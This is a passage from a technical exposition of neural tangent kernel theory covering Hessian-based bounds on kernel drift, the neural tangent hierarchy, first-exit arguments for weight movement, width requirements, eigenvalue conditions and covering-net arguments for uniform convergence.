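If the activation function is smooth, its derivative has no jumps to count, and we can instead bound the kernel's change using the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the output f(x; θ) with respect to the weights. Between two points in weight space, the gradient changes by at most the distance between them times the largest operator norm of H on the line segment joining them. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) conclude in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that if $\|H\|\le\varepsilon$ throughout a ball of radius R around the starting weights, the kernel changes by at most order εR inside the ball.

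Their simplest example is a network with one hidden layer, a one-dimensional input and fixed output weights $v_j=\pm1$:

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\,\sigma(w_jx),\qquad \frac{\partial^2f}{\partial w_j^2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,v_j\,\sigma''(w_jx)\,x^2 .$$

The mixed second derivatives are zero because no two weights share a neuron. The Hessian is therefore diagonal, and its operator norm is its largest entry in absolute value, which is of order $1/\sqrt m$. The gradient also has $m$ entries of order $1/\sqrt m$, but its norm combines all of them and is of order $\sqrt{m\cdot(1/m)}=1$. Widening the network therefore shrinks the Hessian's norm but not the gradient's.

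Liu and colleagues prove the same for deep networks with a linear output layer. With high probability, $\|H\|$ is of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors, in any ball of fixed radius. As in the small example, this is because the largest derivative of the output with respect to a hidden neuron controls the Hessian, while the length of the vector of all these derivatives controls the kernel. Their theorem also covers convolutional and residual networks, with the narrowest hidden layer setting the rate.

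The same bound controls how far the network is from its linear approximation. By Taylor's theorem,

$$\Big|f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0)-\big\langle\nabla f(x;\theta_0),\,\theta-\theta_0\big\rangle\Big|\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\sup\|H\|\;\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2 ,$$

and the right-hand side is of order $1/\sqrt m$ if the weights move a distance of order 1.

### Is the movement really small?

Liu and colleagues use their result to dispute a common explanation of lazy training, that the kernel stays constant because the weights barely move. Each weight in the small example moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$, but the Euclidean distance that the weights travel together cannot shrink with width. To change the output at x from $f_0(x)$ to y, the weights must travel at least $|y-f_0(x)|$ divided by the largest gradient length, and both quantities are of order 1.

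Passing the output of a wide network through a non-linear function φ separates the two explanations. The weights can start at the same values and move in the same way, but the kernel at (x, x) is multiplied by $\varphi'(f(x))^2$, which changes as the output changes. If φ is tanh and training takes the final output from 0 to 0.8, this factor falls from 1 to $(1-0.64)^2\approx0.13$ at every width. The Hessian also gains the term $\varphi''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}$, which doesn't shrink as the network widens. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network, even a linear one, generally also stops the network from being nearly linear in its weights.

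This is less of a conflict with Chizat and colleagues than it sounds. Their criterion for laziness is that the product

$$\|f_0(X)-y\|\cdot\frac{\|H\|}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

should be small. They multiply the output of the model by a large constant, which is equivalent to dividing the labels by that constant, and so make the first factor small. In the wide networks discussed here the first factor keeps its ordinary size, and the second one vanishes because of the Hessian.

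The choice of norm also matters for the proof. Zhu, whose Lean proof required choosing how to measure distances between weights, works out the sup norm case, where the size of a change in the weights is the largest change in any one neuron. Changing every output weight by 1 and moving every hidden weight vector by a length of 1 in the direction of the input x is a change of size 1 in this norm. The m neurons all contribute with the same sign, and at hidden weights of zero the second derivative in this direction is $2\sqrt m\,\sigma'(0)\,\|x\|$. The Hessian therefore grows like $\sqrt m$ in the sup norm, and combining it with a movement of order 1 gives a useless Taylor remainder of order $\sqrt m$. In the Euclidean norm the same change has squared length $2m$, and dividing the second derivative by $2m$ gives the expected order $1/\sqrt m$.

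Zhu points out that this rules out a method of proof but does not show that linearisation fails during training. The method fails only because it allows a single neuron to move by order 1, which is far too pessimistic. Zhu's own convergence theorem shows that no neuron moves further than order $1/\sqrt m$, and $\sqrt m\cdot(1/\sqrt m)^2 = 1/\sqrt m$.

A rate of $1/\sqrt m$ can still have enormous constants. Zhu's theorem requires that the drift lower the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix by at most $\lambda_0/4$. If each entry is bounded separately, then with 16 training inputs and $\lambda_0=0.05$, every entry must stay within $0.05/(4\cdot16)\approx0.0008$ of its starting value. For tanh and inputs of length 1, the bound on an entry's drift is 14 times the furthest that any neuron moves, and for labels of ±1 that movement is at most $3{,}840/\sqrt m$. Together, these bounds require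 about $5\times10^{15}$ neurons. Zhu's figures are 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ for 16 inputs and 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ for 32.

### Drift along the path that training takes

These bounds hold for every set of weights within the allowed distance, including weights that training would never reach. Along the path training actually takes, the kernel should change much less than the bounds allow. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

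| Weights considered | Order of the drift | Width 10,000 | Width 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, anywhere within $m^{1/4}$ of the start | $m^{-1/12}$ | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| ReLU, anywhere within 1 | $m^{-1/6}$ | 0.22 | 0.046 |
| Smooth, anywhere within 1 | $m^{-1/2}$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Smooth, on the training path | $m^{-1}$ | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

Counting neurons in a network with one hidden layer explains the last step, from $1/\sqrt m$ to $1/m$. The kernel is an average over $m$ neurons, each of which moves by about $1/\sqrt m$. In the worst case, every neuron moves in the direction that raises the kernel, and the average rises by about $1/\sqrt m$. But gradient descent moves a neuron's hidden weights in proportion to its output weight, whose sign is random, so roughly half of the neurons raise the kernel and half lower it. A sum of $m$ terms with random signs is of order $\sqrt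 m$ instead of $m$, so the drift is of order $\frac1m\cdot\sqrt m\cdot\frac1{\sqrt m}=\frac1m$.

The ReLU bound is pessimistic for a similar reason. Spreading a movement of total length 1 evenly over 10,000 neurons shifts each neuron's input by 0.01. About 40 neurons switch on or off, compared with 576 when the whole movement goes to the neurons nearest zero. If the shifts have random signs, about as many neurons switch on as off.

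Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, turn the argument about signs into a theorem for deep networks. The kernel obeys an equation of the same form as the network's output,

$$\frac{d}{dt}K_t(x,x')=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nK^{(3)}_t(x,x',x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big),$$

where $K^{(3)}$ is a new kernel that takes three inputs. The rate of change of $K^{(3)}$ depends in the same way on a kernel $K^{(4)}$ with four inputs, and so on without end. This sequence of equations is the neural tangent hierarchy.

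Up to logarithms, the kernel with r inputs is at most of order $m^{1-r/2}$, which gives $1/\sqrt m$ for $K^{(3)}$ and 1/m for $K^{(4)}$. If $K^{(3)}$ were really of order $1/\sqrt m$, the drift would be too. At the random start, however, the leading term vanishes for every odd r. Reversing the signs of all the output weights reverses the sign of $K^{(3)}$, and both sets of signs are equally likely, so $K^{(3)}$ averages to zero and only a fluctuation of order 1/m is left. After that, $K^{(3)}$ changes at a rate of order 1/m, because $K^{(4)}$ is of that order. Together these give

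$$\Big|\frac{d}{dt}K_t(x,x')\Big|\;\le\;\frac{(1+t)\,(\ln m)^{C}}{m}$$

up to a constant factor, for training inputs x and x′. With mirrored initialisation and a smooth activation function the cancellation at the start is exact. Swapping the two copies reverses the sign of $K^{(3)}$ but leaves the starting weights as they are, so $K^{(3)}_0=0$.

This bound matches earlier experiments, in which the drift looked closer to 1/m than to the $1/\sqrt m$ that theory then guaranteed. It also reduces the width needed to prove that training fits the data. Huang and Yau need a width of order $(n/\lambda)^3$ up to logarithms, where λ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the starting kernel matrix. The earlier result needed a fourth power. They can also truncate the hierarchy by holding the kernel with p inputs constant, and use the remaining equations to predict how the kernel will change.

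The assumptions are fairly strong. The activation function needs many bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU. Any small group of training inputs must be linearly independent, which is impossible for one-dimensional inputs. The bound holds up to a time somewhat below $\sqrt m$, and integrating it gives a drift that grows with the square of the training time. In *Towards an Understanding of Residual Networks Using Neural Tangent Hierarchy (NTH)*, Li, Luo and Yip (2022) study residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input. They assume only that no two training inputs are parallel, and they prove the same rate for the part of the kernel that comes from the output weights, with an exponent C that does not depend on depth.

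Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, obtain 1/m with a counting rule adapted from particle physics. The rule bounds the average, over random initial weights, of a product whose factors are the network's output and its derivatives with respect to the weights. The derivatives are matched in pairs, and each pair is summed over all weights. Each factor is a point in a graph, and two points are joined if their factors share a matched pair. If the graph has q points, with e connected groups of even size and o of odd size, the average is at most of order $m^{\,e+o/2-q/2}$.

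The rate of change of the kernel has four factors: one second derivative, two first derivatives and the output. The second derivative is paired with each first derivative, so these three factors form one group, and the output forms a group of its own. There are no even-sized groups, two odd-sized groups and four factors (e = 0, o = 2, q = 4), so the exponent is −1. The kernel has two first derivatives in a single group of two, so its exponent is 1 − 1 = 0, as expected.

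In general the rule is a conjecture. Dyer and Gur-Ari prove it for linear networks, for ReLU networks when all the inputs are equal, and for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. They also tested it at random initialization on networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192. The fitted exponents for the kernel's rate of change were −0.98 for linear, −1.03 for ReLU and −1.01 for tanh networks. To get from the initial rate to the drift at a later time, they assume that the kernel has a Taylor series in t and that they can take the large-width limit term by term. Under these assumptions, the drift is of order 1/m at any fixed time for both stochastic gradient descent and gradient flow.

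A drift of order $1/m$ would be smaller than the error at the random start, which is of order $1/\sqrt m$ even for a single pair of inputs. The error at the start would then account for most of the distance between $K_t$ and $K^{NT}$, whereas the drift is the larger term in the bound of Li and colleagues. But neither of the $1/m$ results can replace Proposition 34 in the proof of uniform convergence. Huang and Yau bound the kernel only between training inputs and for a limited time, Dyer and Gur-Ari treat fixed inputs at a fixed time, and neither proves the rate for ReLU networks with distinct inputs.

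## Why the weights stay near their starting values throughout training

The bound on the kernel drift assumes that every weight matrix stays within a distance of order $m^{1/4}$ of its initial value. The obvious proof of this is circular. The weights move little if the residual decays fast, since the residual drives them. The residual decays fast if the smallest eigenvalue of $K_t(X,X)$ stays well above zero, which it does if the kernel changes little. But the only bound we have so far on the kernel drift assumes that the weights move little.

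*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, gives the argument in three steps. The kernel is positive definite at the start of training. If it stays positive definite, the error decays. With enough width, the weights then move too little for the kernel to change much. The difficulty is that the second step assumes the kernel stays positive definite, which only the third step can justify.

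We suppose that the weights do leave the allowed region, and consider the first moment they reach its edge. All the bounds hold until then, and they are strong enough to show that the weights cannot have moved that far. This is called a first-exit, or bootstrap, argument.

### The argument step by step

Li and colleagues give the argument in their Lemmas 40 to 42. Let $r_s=f_s(X)-y$ be the residual at time $s$. With mirrored initialisation the output starts at zero, so $\|r_0\|=\|y\|$. Suppose some weight matrix eventually moves further than $m^{1/4}$ from its starting value, and let $t^*$ be the first time any weight matrix is exactly that far away.

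1. Up to $t^*$, every matrix is within $m^{1/4}$ of its start. The drift bound therefore applies, and each entry of $K_s(X,X)$ is within order $m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\ln m}$ of the corresponding entry of $K^{NT}(X,X)$.
2. If the network is wide enough, these differences lower the smallest eigenvalue by at most $\lambda_0/2$, so it stays at $\lambda_0/2$ or above. The equation of motion then gives
$$\frac{d}{ds}\|r_s\|^2\le-\frac{\lambda_0}{n}\|r_s\|^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|r_s\|^2\le e^{-\lambda_0s/n}\,\|y\|^2 .$$
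3. Because the residual decays exponentially, the weights can travel at most some total distance D, which does not depend on m.
4. If $m^{1/4}>D$, every matrix is still closer than $m^{1/4}$ to its start at time $t^*$. This contradicts the choice of $t^*$, so no such time exists and the bounds hold for all $t\ge0$.

As long as the weights are within a distance $m^{1/4}$ of their starting values, they are also within a smaller distance $D$. Because the weights move continuously, they would have to pass through the distances between $D$ and $m^{1/4}$ before moving farther than $m^{1/4}$. The smaller bound rules this out, so the weights stay within $D$ throughout training.

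The drift bound applies even though $t^*$ depends on the random starting weights, because Proposition 34 covers all movements of the allowed size at once.

Li and colleagues track two bounds, one on the weights and one on the decaying residual, and define their exit time as the first time either quantity reaches its bound. As printed, this definition makes the exit time t = 0, because the residual equals its bound there. The slip is harmless because Lemma 40 derives the decay from the bound on the weights alone, so it is enough to track the weights, as in the steps above.

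### How far the weights travel

The distance D comes from integrating the speed of the weights. By the gradient flow equation,

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\,\sup_{s\le t}\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_s)\|\int_0^t\|r_s\|\,ds .$$

The residual norm is at most $e^{-\lambda_0s/(2n)}\|y\|$, and the integral of this over all times is $2n\|y\|/\lambda_0$. The gradient at $x_i$ has length of order $\|\tilde x_i\|$, where $\tilde x_i$ is the input with a 1 appended. The factor n from the integral cancels the 1/n in front, which leaves

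$$D\;\approx\;\frac{\|y\|}{\lambda_0}\sum_{i=1}^n\|\tilde x_i\|$$

up to a constant. Lemma 41 has an additional factor of n, but the calculation in its proof doesn't need it. Either way, the width does not appear. A wider network has more weights to move, but the gradient length and the time needed to fit the data stay about the same.

When the kernel is fixed, the weights end up at a distance of exactly $\sqrt{y^{\top}K^{NT}(X,X)^{-1}y}$ from their start. For the two inputs 1 and −1 with labels 1 and −1, y lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 4.629, so the distance is $\sqrt{2/4.629}\approx0.66$. The integral bound, with gradients of length $\sqrt7$, gives 3.2, about five times the true distance. The bound is this loose partly because it uses the slower decay rate and partly because it adds the lengths of the two gradients as if they pointed the same way.

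### Why the bound covers all times at once

The distance D includes the whole integral from zero to infinity, so it does not depend on how long the network is trained, and we can take the supremum over all $t\ge0$. If we only knew that the residual decayed like $1/(1+s)$, the integral would grow like $\ln t$, and the bound would exceed $m^{1/4}$ at some finite time. The argument also fails for the cross-entropy loss, which approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit.

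For a limited training time, we don't need $\lambda_0$ to control the weights. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, so

$$\int_0^t\Big\|\frac{d\theta_s}{ds}\Big\|^2ds=\mathcal L(\theta_0)-\mathcal L(\theta_t)\le\frac{\|y\|^2}{2n}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights travel at most $\|y\|\sqrt{t/(2n)}$ by time t, which is at most $\sqrt{t/2}$ if the labels lie between −1 and 1. They therefore stay within $m^{1/4}$ of their starting values until at least $t=2\sqrt m$, or t = 20,000 at a width of 100 million, however small $\lambda_0$ is. This estimate doesn't show that the network fits its data, and the bound grows without limit as t goes to infinity. The assumption on $\lambda_0$ fixes both problems but requires a much wider network.

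### How wide the network has to be

The most demanding requirement comes from step 2, where the kernel matrix has to stay close enough to its limit to keep half of $\lambda_0$. Li and colleagues bound the norm of the difference by the sum of its n² entries and replace $m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\ln m}$ by the slightly larger $m^{-1/15}$, which removes the logarithm. The requirement becomes $n^2m^{-1/15}\le\lambda_0/2$ up to a constant. Solving for m, and adding a term for the failure probability, gives

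$$m\;\ge\;C_1\Big[\Big(\frac{n^2}{\lambda_0}\Big)^{15}+\Big(\ln\frac{C_2n^2}{\delta}\Big)^5\Big].$$

With n = 10, $\lambda_0=1$ and a constant of 1, the first term is $100^{15}=10^{30}$ neurons per layer. The constant is unlikely to be 1, since any factor of 2 in the drift bound multiplies the required width by $2^{15}\approx33{,}000$. If $\lambda_0$ is 0.05, the requirement rises to about $3\times10^{49}$.

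The other terms are small by comparison. A failure probability of δ = 0.01 adds about 66,000 neurons. The requirement that D be smaller than $m^{1/4}$ contributes $(n\sum_i\|\tilde x_i\|\,\|y\|/\lambda_0)^5$, which is about $2\times10^{13}$ for ten inputs of length 1 with labels ±1. The required width therefore depends mainly on how sensitive the kernel is to weight movement, rather than on how far the weights move.

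Much of the $10^{30}$ is avoidable. The operator norm of an n × n matrix is at most n times its largest entry, so n can replace n² in the condition, which brings it down to $10^{15}$. We could also run the first-exit argument with a ball of radius 2D in place of $m^{1/4}$. The drift is then of order $D^{1/3}m^{-1/6}\sqrt{\ln m}$, and the condition becomes roughly

$$m\;\ge\;\Big(\frac n{\lambda_0}\Big)^6D^2(\ln m)^3 .$$

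For the same ten inputs, D is about 45, which gives about $10^{14}$ neurons, again with all constants set to 1. Li and colleagues only need some polynomial in n and $1/\lambda_0$ to be enough, and don't try to make it small.

### What makes the smallest eigenvalue small

If $\lambda_0=0$, there is a direction $v$ with $K^{NT}(X,X)v=0$, and under kernel gradient flow the part of the residual along $v$ never changes. The simplest case is an input that appears twice with different labels, which no function can fit.

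For distinct inputs, Li and colleagues prove that $\lambda_0>0$ by expanding $\kappa_0$ and $\kappa_1$ in power series. All the coefficients are non-negative, so apart from the scaling by input lengths and the added constant 1, $K^{NT}$ is a sum of powers of the cosine $\bar u$ with non-negative coefficients, infinitely many of them positive. Such a sum is strictly positive definite for distinct directions on a half-sphere. Appending a 1 to each input ensures that distinct inputs have distinct directions, which is why *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* keeps a bias in the first layer. Without biases, a ReLU network's gradient at $2x$ is a multiple of its gradient at $x$, so a training set containing both would make the kernel matrix singular.

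A positive eigenvalue can still be tiny, and a single pair of close inputs is enough to make it so. Applying the kernel matrix to the vector with $1/\sqrt2$ at one input, $-1/\sqrt2$ at the other and zeros elsewhere shows that

$$\lambda_0\;\le\;\tfrac12\big(K^{NT}(x,x)+K^{NT}(x',x')-2K^{NT}(x,x')\big),$$

and the right-hand side goes to zero as x′ approaches x. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, find that for two inputs of length 1 separated by a small angle θ, the smallest eigenvalue is of order θ. The table shows the effect for the network with two hidden layers as the inputs 1 and −1 move together. The distances are those for a fixed kernel.

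| Inputs | $\lambda_0$ | Distance the weights travel, labels 1 and −1 | Distance, labels equal to the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.24 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 and −0.01 | 0.020 | 10 | 0.10 |

Placing more inputs in the same region reduces the smallest distance between them. In *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024) use such distances to bound the smallest eigenvalue of the starting kernel for inputs on the unit sphere and sufficiently wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. With high probability, this eigenvalue is at most of the order of the smallest distance between two inputs. Up to logarithms, it is at least of order $\delta^2/d^3$, where $d$ is the input dimension and $\delta$ is the smallest distance from any input to another input or to that other input's mirror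 image through the origin.

For n random inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, this puts the eigenvalue between $n^{-4/(d-1)}$ and $n^{-2/(d-1)}$, again up to constants and logarithms. With 10,000 inputs, the range is $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ in three dimensions and 0.16 to 0.40 in 21 dimensions, because random points in many dimensions are rarely close to each other. If the dimension grows at least as fast as $\ln n$, the eigenvalue does not shrink with n, apart from logarithmic factors.

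In low dimensions, the condition of Li and colleagues requires very large widths. For n evenly spaced inputs on an interval, $\lambda_0$ is at most of order 1/n, so the required width grows at least like $(n^3)^{15}=n^{45}$. But with one hidden layer, the slowest part of the fit takes time of order n². By the estimate for limited training times, a width of order n⁴ is enough to keep the weights within $m^{1/4}$ of their starting values for that long.

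When the inputs are random, so is $\lambda_0$. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* therefore restricts its analysis to the event that $\lambda_0$ exceeds a fixed positive number, and replaces the network with zero outside that event so that an average over all data sets is well defined.

Marreddy and Liu argue that the smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_0$, is the wrong quantity for predicting real training. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The classical bound, which depends on $\lambda_0$, stayed almost flat while the loss fell quickly. The bound describes the worst case, in which the labels lie along the eigenvector of $\lambda_0$. In their experiments, the squared component of the labels along an eigenvector was roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue, except for the largest few eigenvalues.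 Their explanation is that similar inputs tend to have similar labels.

The last column of the table is a small example of this. When the labels get closer together along with the inputs, the weights move less, even though $\lambda_0$ shrinks. Label noise makes the weights move farther. Independent noise has the same expected squared component along every eigenvector, including those with tiny eigenvalues, so a network that fits noisy labels exactly has to fit these slow directions too. The theorem of Li and colleagues allows any labels, so it has to cover the worst case.

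### A machine-checked proof for tanh networks

The only end-to-end version of this argument that a computer has checked, as far as Zhu is aware, is Zhu's own Lean proof for networks with one hidden layer. It shows that with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, the gradient flow exists, is unique, and satisfies

$$\|r_t\|^2\le e^{-\lambda_0t/2}\,\|y\|^2$$

on every time interval [0, T]. Zhu's loss has no factor 1/n, so n doesn't appear in the exponent.

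The theorem assumes mirrored initialisation with output weights ±1, bounded inputs, first-layer biases that stay fixed during training, and a bounded activation function with a bounded derivative that doesn't change sharply. Lean also checks that tanh meets these conditions on the activation function. The two remaining assumptions are that $\lambda_0$ is positive and the network is wide enough.

Everything else has a proof: the smallest eigenvalue of the starting kernel matrix, the equation of motion, the drift, the movement of the weights and the existence of the flow. Informal proofs often assume the flow exists. This is less obvious for ReLU because the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, so the standard existence theorem doesn't apply directly.

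Zhu's first submitted version of the paper assumed a bound on how far each neuron moves. The final version derives this bound with a first-exit argument.

Lean does not prove that $\lambda_0>0$ for any particular distribution of starting weights, and Zhu gives an example where this fails. If all hidden weights and biases start at zero, the entries of the kernel matrix are the inner products $\langle x_a,x_b\rangle$, so the matrix is singular whenever there are more inputs than dimensions. Earlier work proves that $\lambda_0$ is positive when the weights are normally distributed and no two inputs are parallel.

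The width conditions have to hold for both parts of the kernel error. For the drift, each neuron moves by at most order $\sqrt n\,\|y\|/(\lambda_0\sqrt m)$, and repeating the earlier calculation for 16 inputs with this general bound gives

$$m\;\ge\;C\,\frac{n^3\|y\|^2}{\lambda_0^4}.$$

For labels ±1, the required width is of order $n^4/\lambda_0^4$, so halving $\lambda_0$ makes it 16 times larger. The table gives the widths for these labels and δ = 0.01, using the median and the smallest value of $\lambda_0$ over ten random draws of the inputs.

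| | 16 inputs, dimension 8 | 32 inputs, dimension 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated $\lambda_0$, ten draws | 0.048 to 0.066 | 0.054 to 0.086 |
| Neurons needed for the kernel at the start | 1.8 to 2.7 × 10⁸ | 3.9 to 9.0 × 10⁸ |
| Neurons needed for the drift | 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

Zhu says that these widths are far larger than those of any network people train. The exponent of $1/\lambda_0$ is much lower than the 15 in Li and colleagues' result because the kernel of a smooth network changes in proportion to how far its neurons move. The theorem is also narrower, since it covers the residual at the training inputs but not the kernel at other inputs.

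### Discrete steps

Real training takes steps of some size η. With a fixed kernel, one step multiplies the part of the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by $1-\eta\lambda/n$. All parts shrink only if η is below 2n divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is 0.43 for the inputs 1 and −1. (Larger steps lead to different behaviour, in which the kernel can change a lot.)

Weights that jump could in principle skip over the gap between D and $m^{1/4}$, so the first-exit argument becomes an induction over steps. If the bounds hold up to step k, the residual has decayed geometrically, and the next step is short enough for the bounds to hold again. The total distance hardly changes, since

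$$\sum_{k=0}^\infty\eta\Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda_0}{2n}\Big)^k=\frac{2n}{\lambda_0},$$

which is the same value as the integral for gradient flow. What the proof needs in addition is a bound on how much the gradient changes within a single step.

*Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (Lyu, 2026) proves such a result for physics-informed networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. These networks learn to satisfy a differential equation at sampled points, so each row of the kernel matrix belongs to a constraint instead of a labelled example. Under Lyu's conditions, the limiting matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue exactly when the constraints are linearly independent, and for the losses used in practice a rank computation can check this before training. If the eigenvalue is positive, the network is wide enough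 and the steps are small enough, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays at least half its limiting value during training, and the loss falls geometrically at every step.

Lyu also ran 770 training runs on eleven problems. In every run at a width above 16, the kernel kept at least half of the reference eigenvalue at every checkpoint. The theorem requires a width more than twelve orders of magnitude larger than the widths Lyu trained, so on these problems the mechanism works in networks far too small for the proof to cover.

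### Stochastic gradients

Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from randomly chosen examples, often a single one, so the residual no longer has to shrink at every step. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* handles this without any assumption on $\lambda_0$, by limiting the training time instead. The paper compares a deep network after T steps with gradient descent using the fixed limiting kernel. It trains only the hidden layers, takes inputs from the unit sphere and again uses mirrored initialisation. Up to logarithms, the mean squared difference between the two predictors over new inputs is at most of order

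$$\frac{C^L\,d\,(\eta T)^4}{m}\ \text{ for full gradients,}\qquad \frac{C^L\,d\,(\eta T)^5}{m}+\eta\ \text{ for stochastic gradients,}$$

where the second bound also averages over the random choice of examples. The product ηT plays the role of the training time t. Training ten times longer therefore takes a network 10,000 times wider for the same guarantee, or 100,000 times wider with stochastic gradients. The extra term η comes from the noise in the gradients, so only smaller steps reduce it. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* takes the same approach for ReLU networks. There the mean squared difference between the network and its linear approximation is of order $m^{-1/3}$, times a polynomial in L and ηT.

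Neither result gives a bound for all $t\ge0$. This may not matter much for predicting new data, because training in both papers stops early, at a time that depends on $n$.

### A non-zero initial output

Without mirrored initialisation, the residual starts at $f_0(X)-y$ instead of $-y$. For an input of length 1, the initial output of this report's network has variance 3 at any width, with 2 coming from the last weight matrix and 1 from the output bias. With labels ±1, the mean square of each starting residual is therefore 4 instead of 1, so the typical length of the residual vector doubles. The first-exit argument still holds with $\|f_0(X)-y\|$ in place of $\|y\|$, but the bound on the movement doubles and the fifth-power term in the width condition grows by a factor of 32.

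Comparing the trained network with its kernel predictor is harder, because the kernel predictor now has to start from a random function too. As the width grows, the initial output approaches a Gaussian process only in distribution, so the difference between the network and its limit can be small only if they share the same source of randomness. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* proves that, with this shared randomness, the two predictors are uniformly close over all inputs in a bounded region and all $t\ge0$ for any sufficiently wide ReLU network, but it gives no rate. It also shows that starting kernel gradient flow from the random initial function $f_0$ has the same effect on the error as starting from zero and subtracting $f_0$ from the function to be learned, which itself worsens statistical performance.

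## From fixed inputs to all inputs: Hölder continuity and covering nets

The bounds so far control the kernel error at every time for a pair of inputs chosen in advance. Corollary 35 of Li and colleagues combines them. If z and z′ are fixed inputs of length at most r, then with high probability $K_t(x,x')$ stays within order $r^2m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\ln m}$ of $K^{NT}(z,z')$ for all t ≥ 0 and all x and x′ within a distance of order 1/m of z and z′, respectively.

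A uniform bound must hold for infinitely many pairs of inputs, but a union bound, which adds up failure probabilities, can only handle finitely many. The standard solution is a covering net (or ε-net), a finite set of points such that every point of the region lies within ε of one of them. We apply the fixed-pair bound to every pair of net points, then use continuity to extend the bound to all other pairs.

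A ball of radius r in d dimensions has a net of about $(r/\varepsilon)^d$ points. This number is often enormous, but the failure probability at a single pair can be even smaller than its inverse. For an average of m independent bounded terms, the error at failure probability δ is about $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/m}$. To cover N pairs at once, we replace δ by δ/N, and the error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}} .$$

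With δ = 0.01, covering a trillion pairs instead of one makes the error only about 2.6 times larger. But if the failure probability at a single pair fell only like 1/m, the union bound would be useless for any net with more than m pairs.

### The limiting kernel between net points

A function f is Hölder continuous with exponent α, where 0 < α ≤ 1, if $|f(x)-f(y)|\le C\|x-y\|^\alpha$ for some constant C and all x and y. The case α = 1 is Lipschitz continuity, which means that the slope is bounded. The square root is a typical example with exponent 1/2. Its slope is infinite at zero, but it never changes by more than $\sqrt s$ over a distance s.

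Proposition 44 of Li and colleagues shows that the limiting kernel is Hölder continuous with exponent $2^{-L}$:

$$\big|K^{NT}(x,x')-K^{NT}(z,z')\big|\;\le\;C\,r^2\,\big\|(x,x')-(z,z')\big\|^{\,2^{-L}} .$$

The proof derives the Hölder exponent from the formula for $K^{NT}$. The cosine $\bar u$ is a Lipschitz function of either input. Both $\kappa_0$ and $\kappa_1$ are built from $\sqrt{1-u^2}$ and $\arccos u$, which have exponent 1/2 on $[-1, 1]$. Sums and products of Hölder functions keep the smaller exponent, while composing them multiplies the exponents. The most deeply nested terms, such as $\kappa_0(u_{L-1})$, compose $L$ of the $\kappa$ functions, so the resulting exponent is $(1/2)^L$.

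This continuity is very weak for deep networks. With five hidden layers the exponent is 1/32, so the bound allows the kernel to change by 0.1 (times the constant) when an input moves by $10^{-32}$. But the bound still goes to zero with the distance, so a fine enough net can make it as small as we like.

### The finite network's kernel jumps

We also need to know how $K_t$ behaves between net points, but for ReLU networks $K_t$ isn't continuous. With one hidden layer, a neuron's first-layer weights $a_j$ contribute to the kernel only if the neuron is active for both inputs. So if the neuron is active for $x'$ and has output weight $w_j$, the kernel at random initialization jumps by $2w_j^2\,|\tilde x\cdot\tilde x'|/m$ when $x$ crosses the boundary $a_j\cdot\tilde x=0$.

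For one-dimensional inputs, each neuron's boundary is a single point, which lies between −1 and 1 with probability 1/2. A network of width m = 10,000 therefore has about 5,000 possible jumps in this interval. With x′ = 1 and a boundary near x = 0.5, the average jump size is 3/m = 0.0003. The jump doesn't shrink as two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary approach each other, so the finite-width kernel isn't Hölder continuous for any exponent.

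Li and colleagues say their proof first establishes the Hölder continuity of both $K_t$ and $K^{NT}$. For $K_t$, however, their appendix proves only Proposition 34, which bounds the change in the kernel when x and x′ are within a distance of order 1/m of z and z′. This bound does not go to zero as x approaches z, so it does not establish Hölder continuity. It is still enough for the proof, which only needs the change between net points to stay below the final error.

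Allowing for this extra movement barely weakens the bound, since moving an input by $1/m$ affects the first layer far less than do the weight movements of size $m^{1/4}$ that the proof already allows.

### The uniform theorem

With these two facts, Proposition 45 follows in a few steps.

1. The weights stay within order $m^{1/4}$ of their start for all t ≥ 0, except with probability δ/2. This is a statement about the weights alone, so it does not have to be repeated for each pair of inputs.
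2. Choose a net with spacing $\varepsilon=m^{-2^L}$. It has order $r^d\,m^{d\,2^L}$ points, and the logarithm of this number is of order $\ln m$ if d and L are fixed and r grows at most like a power of m.
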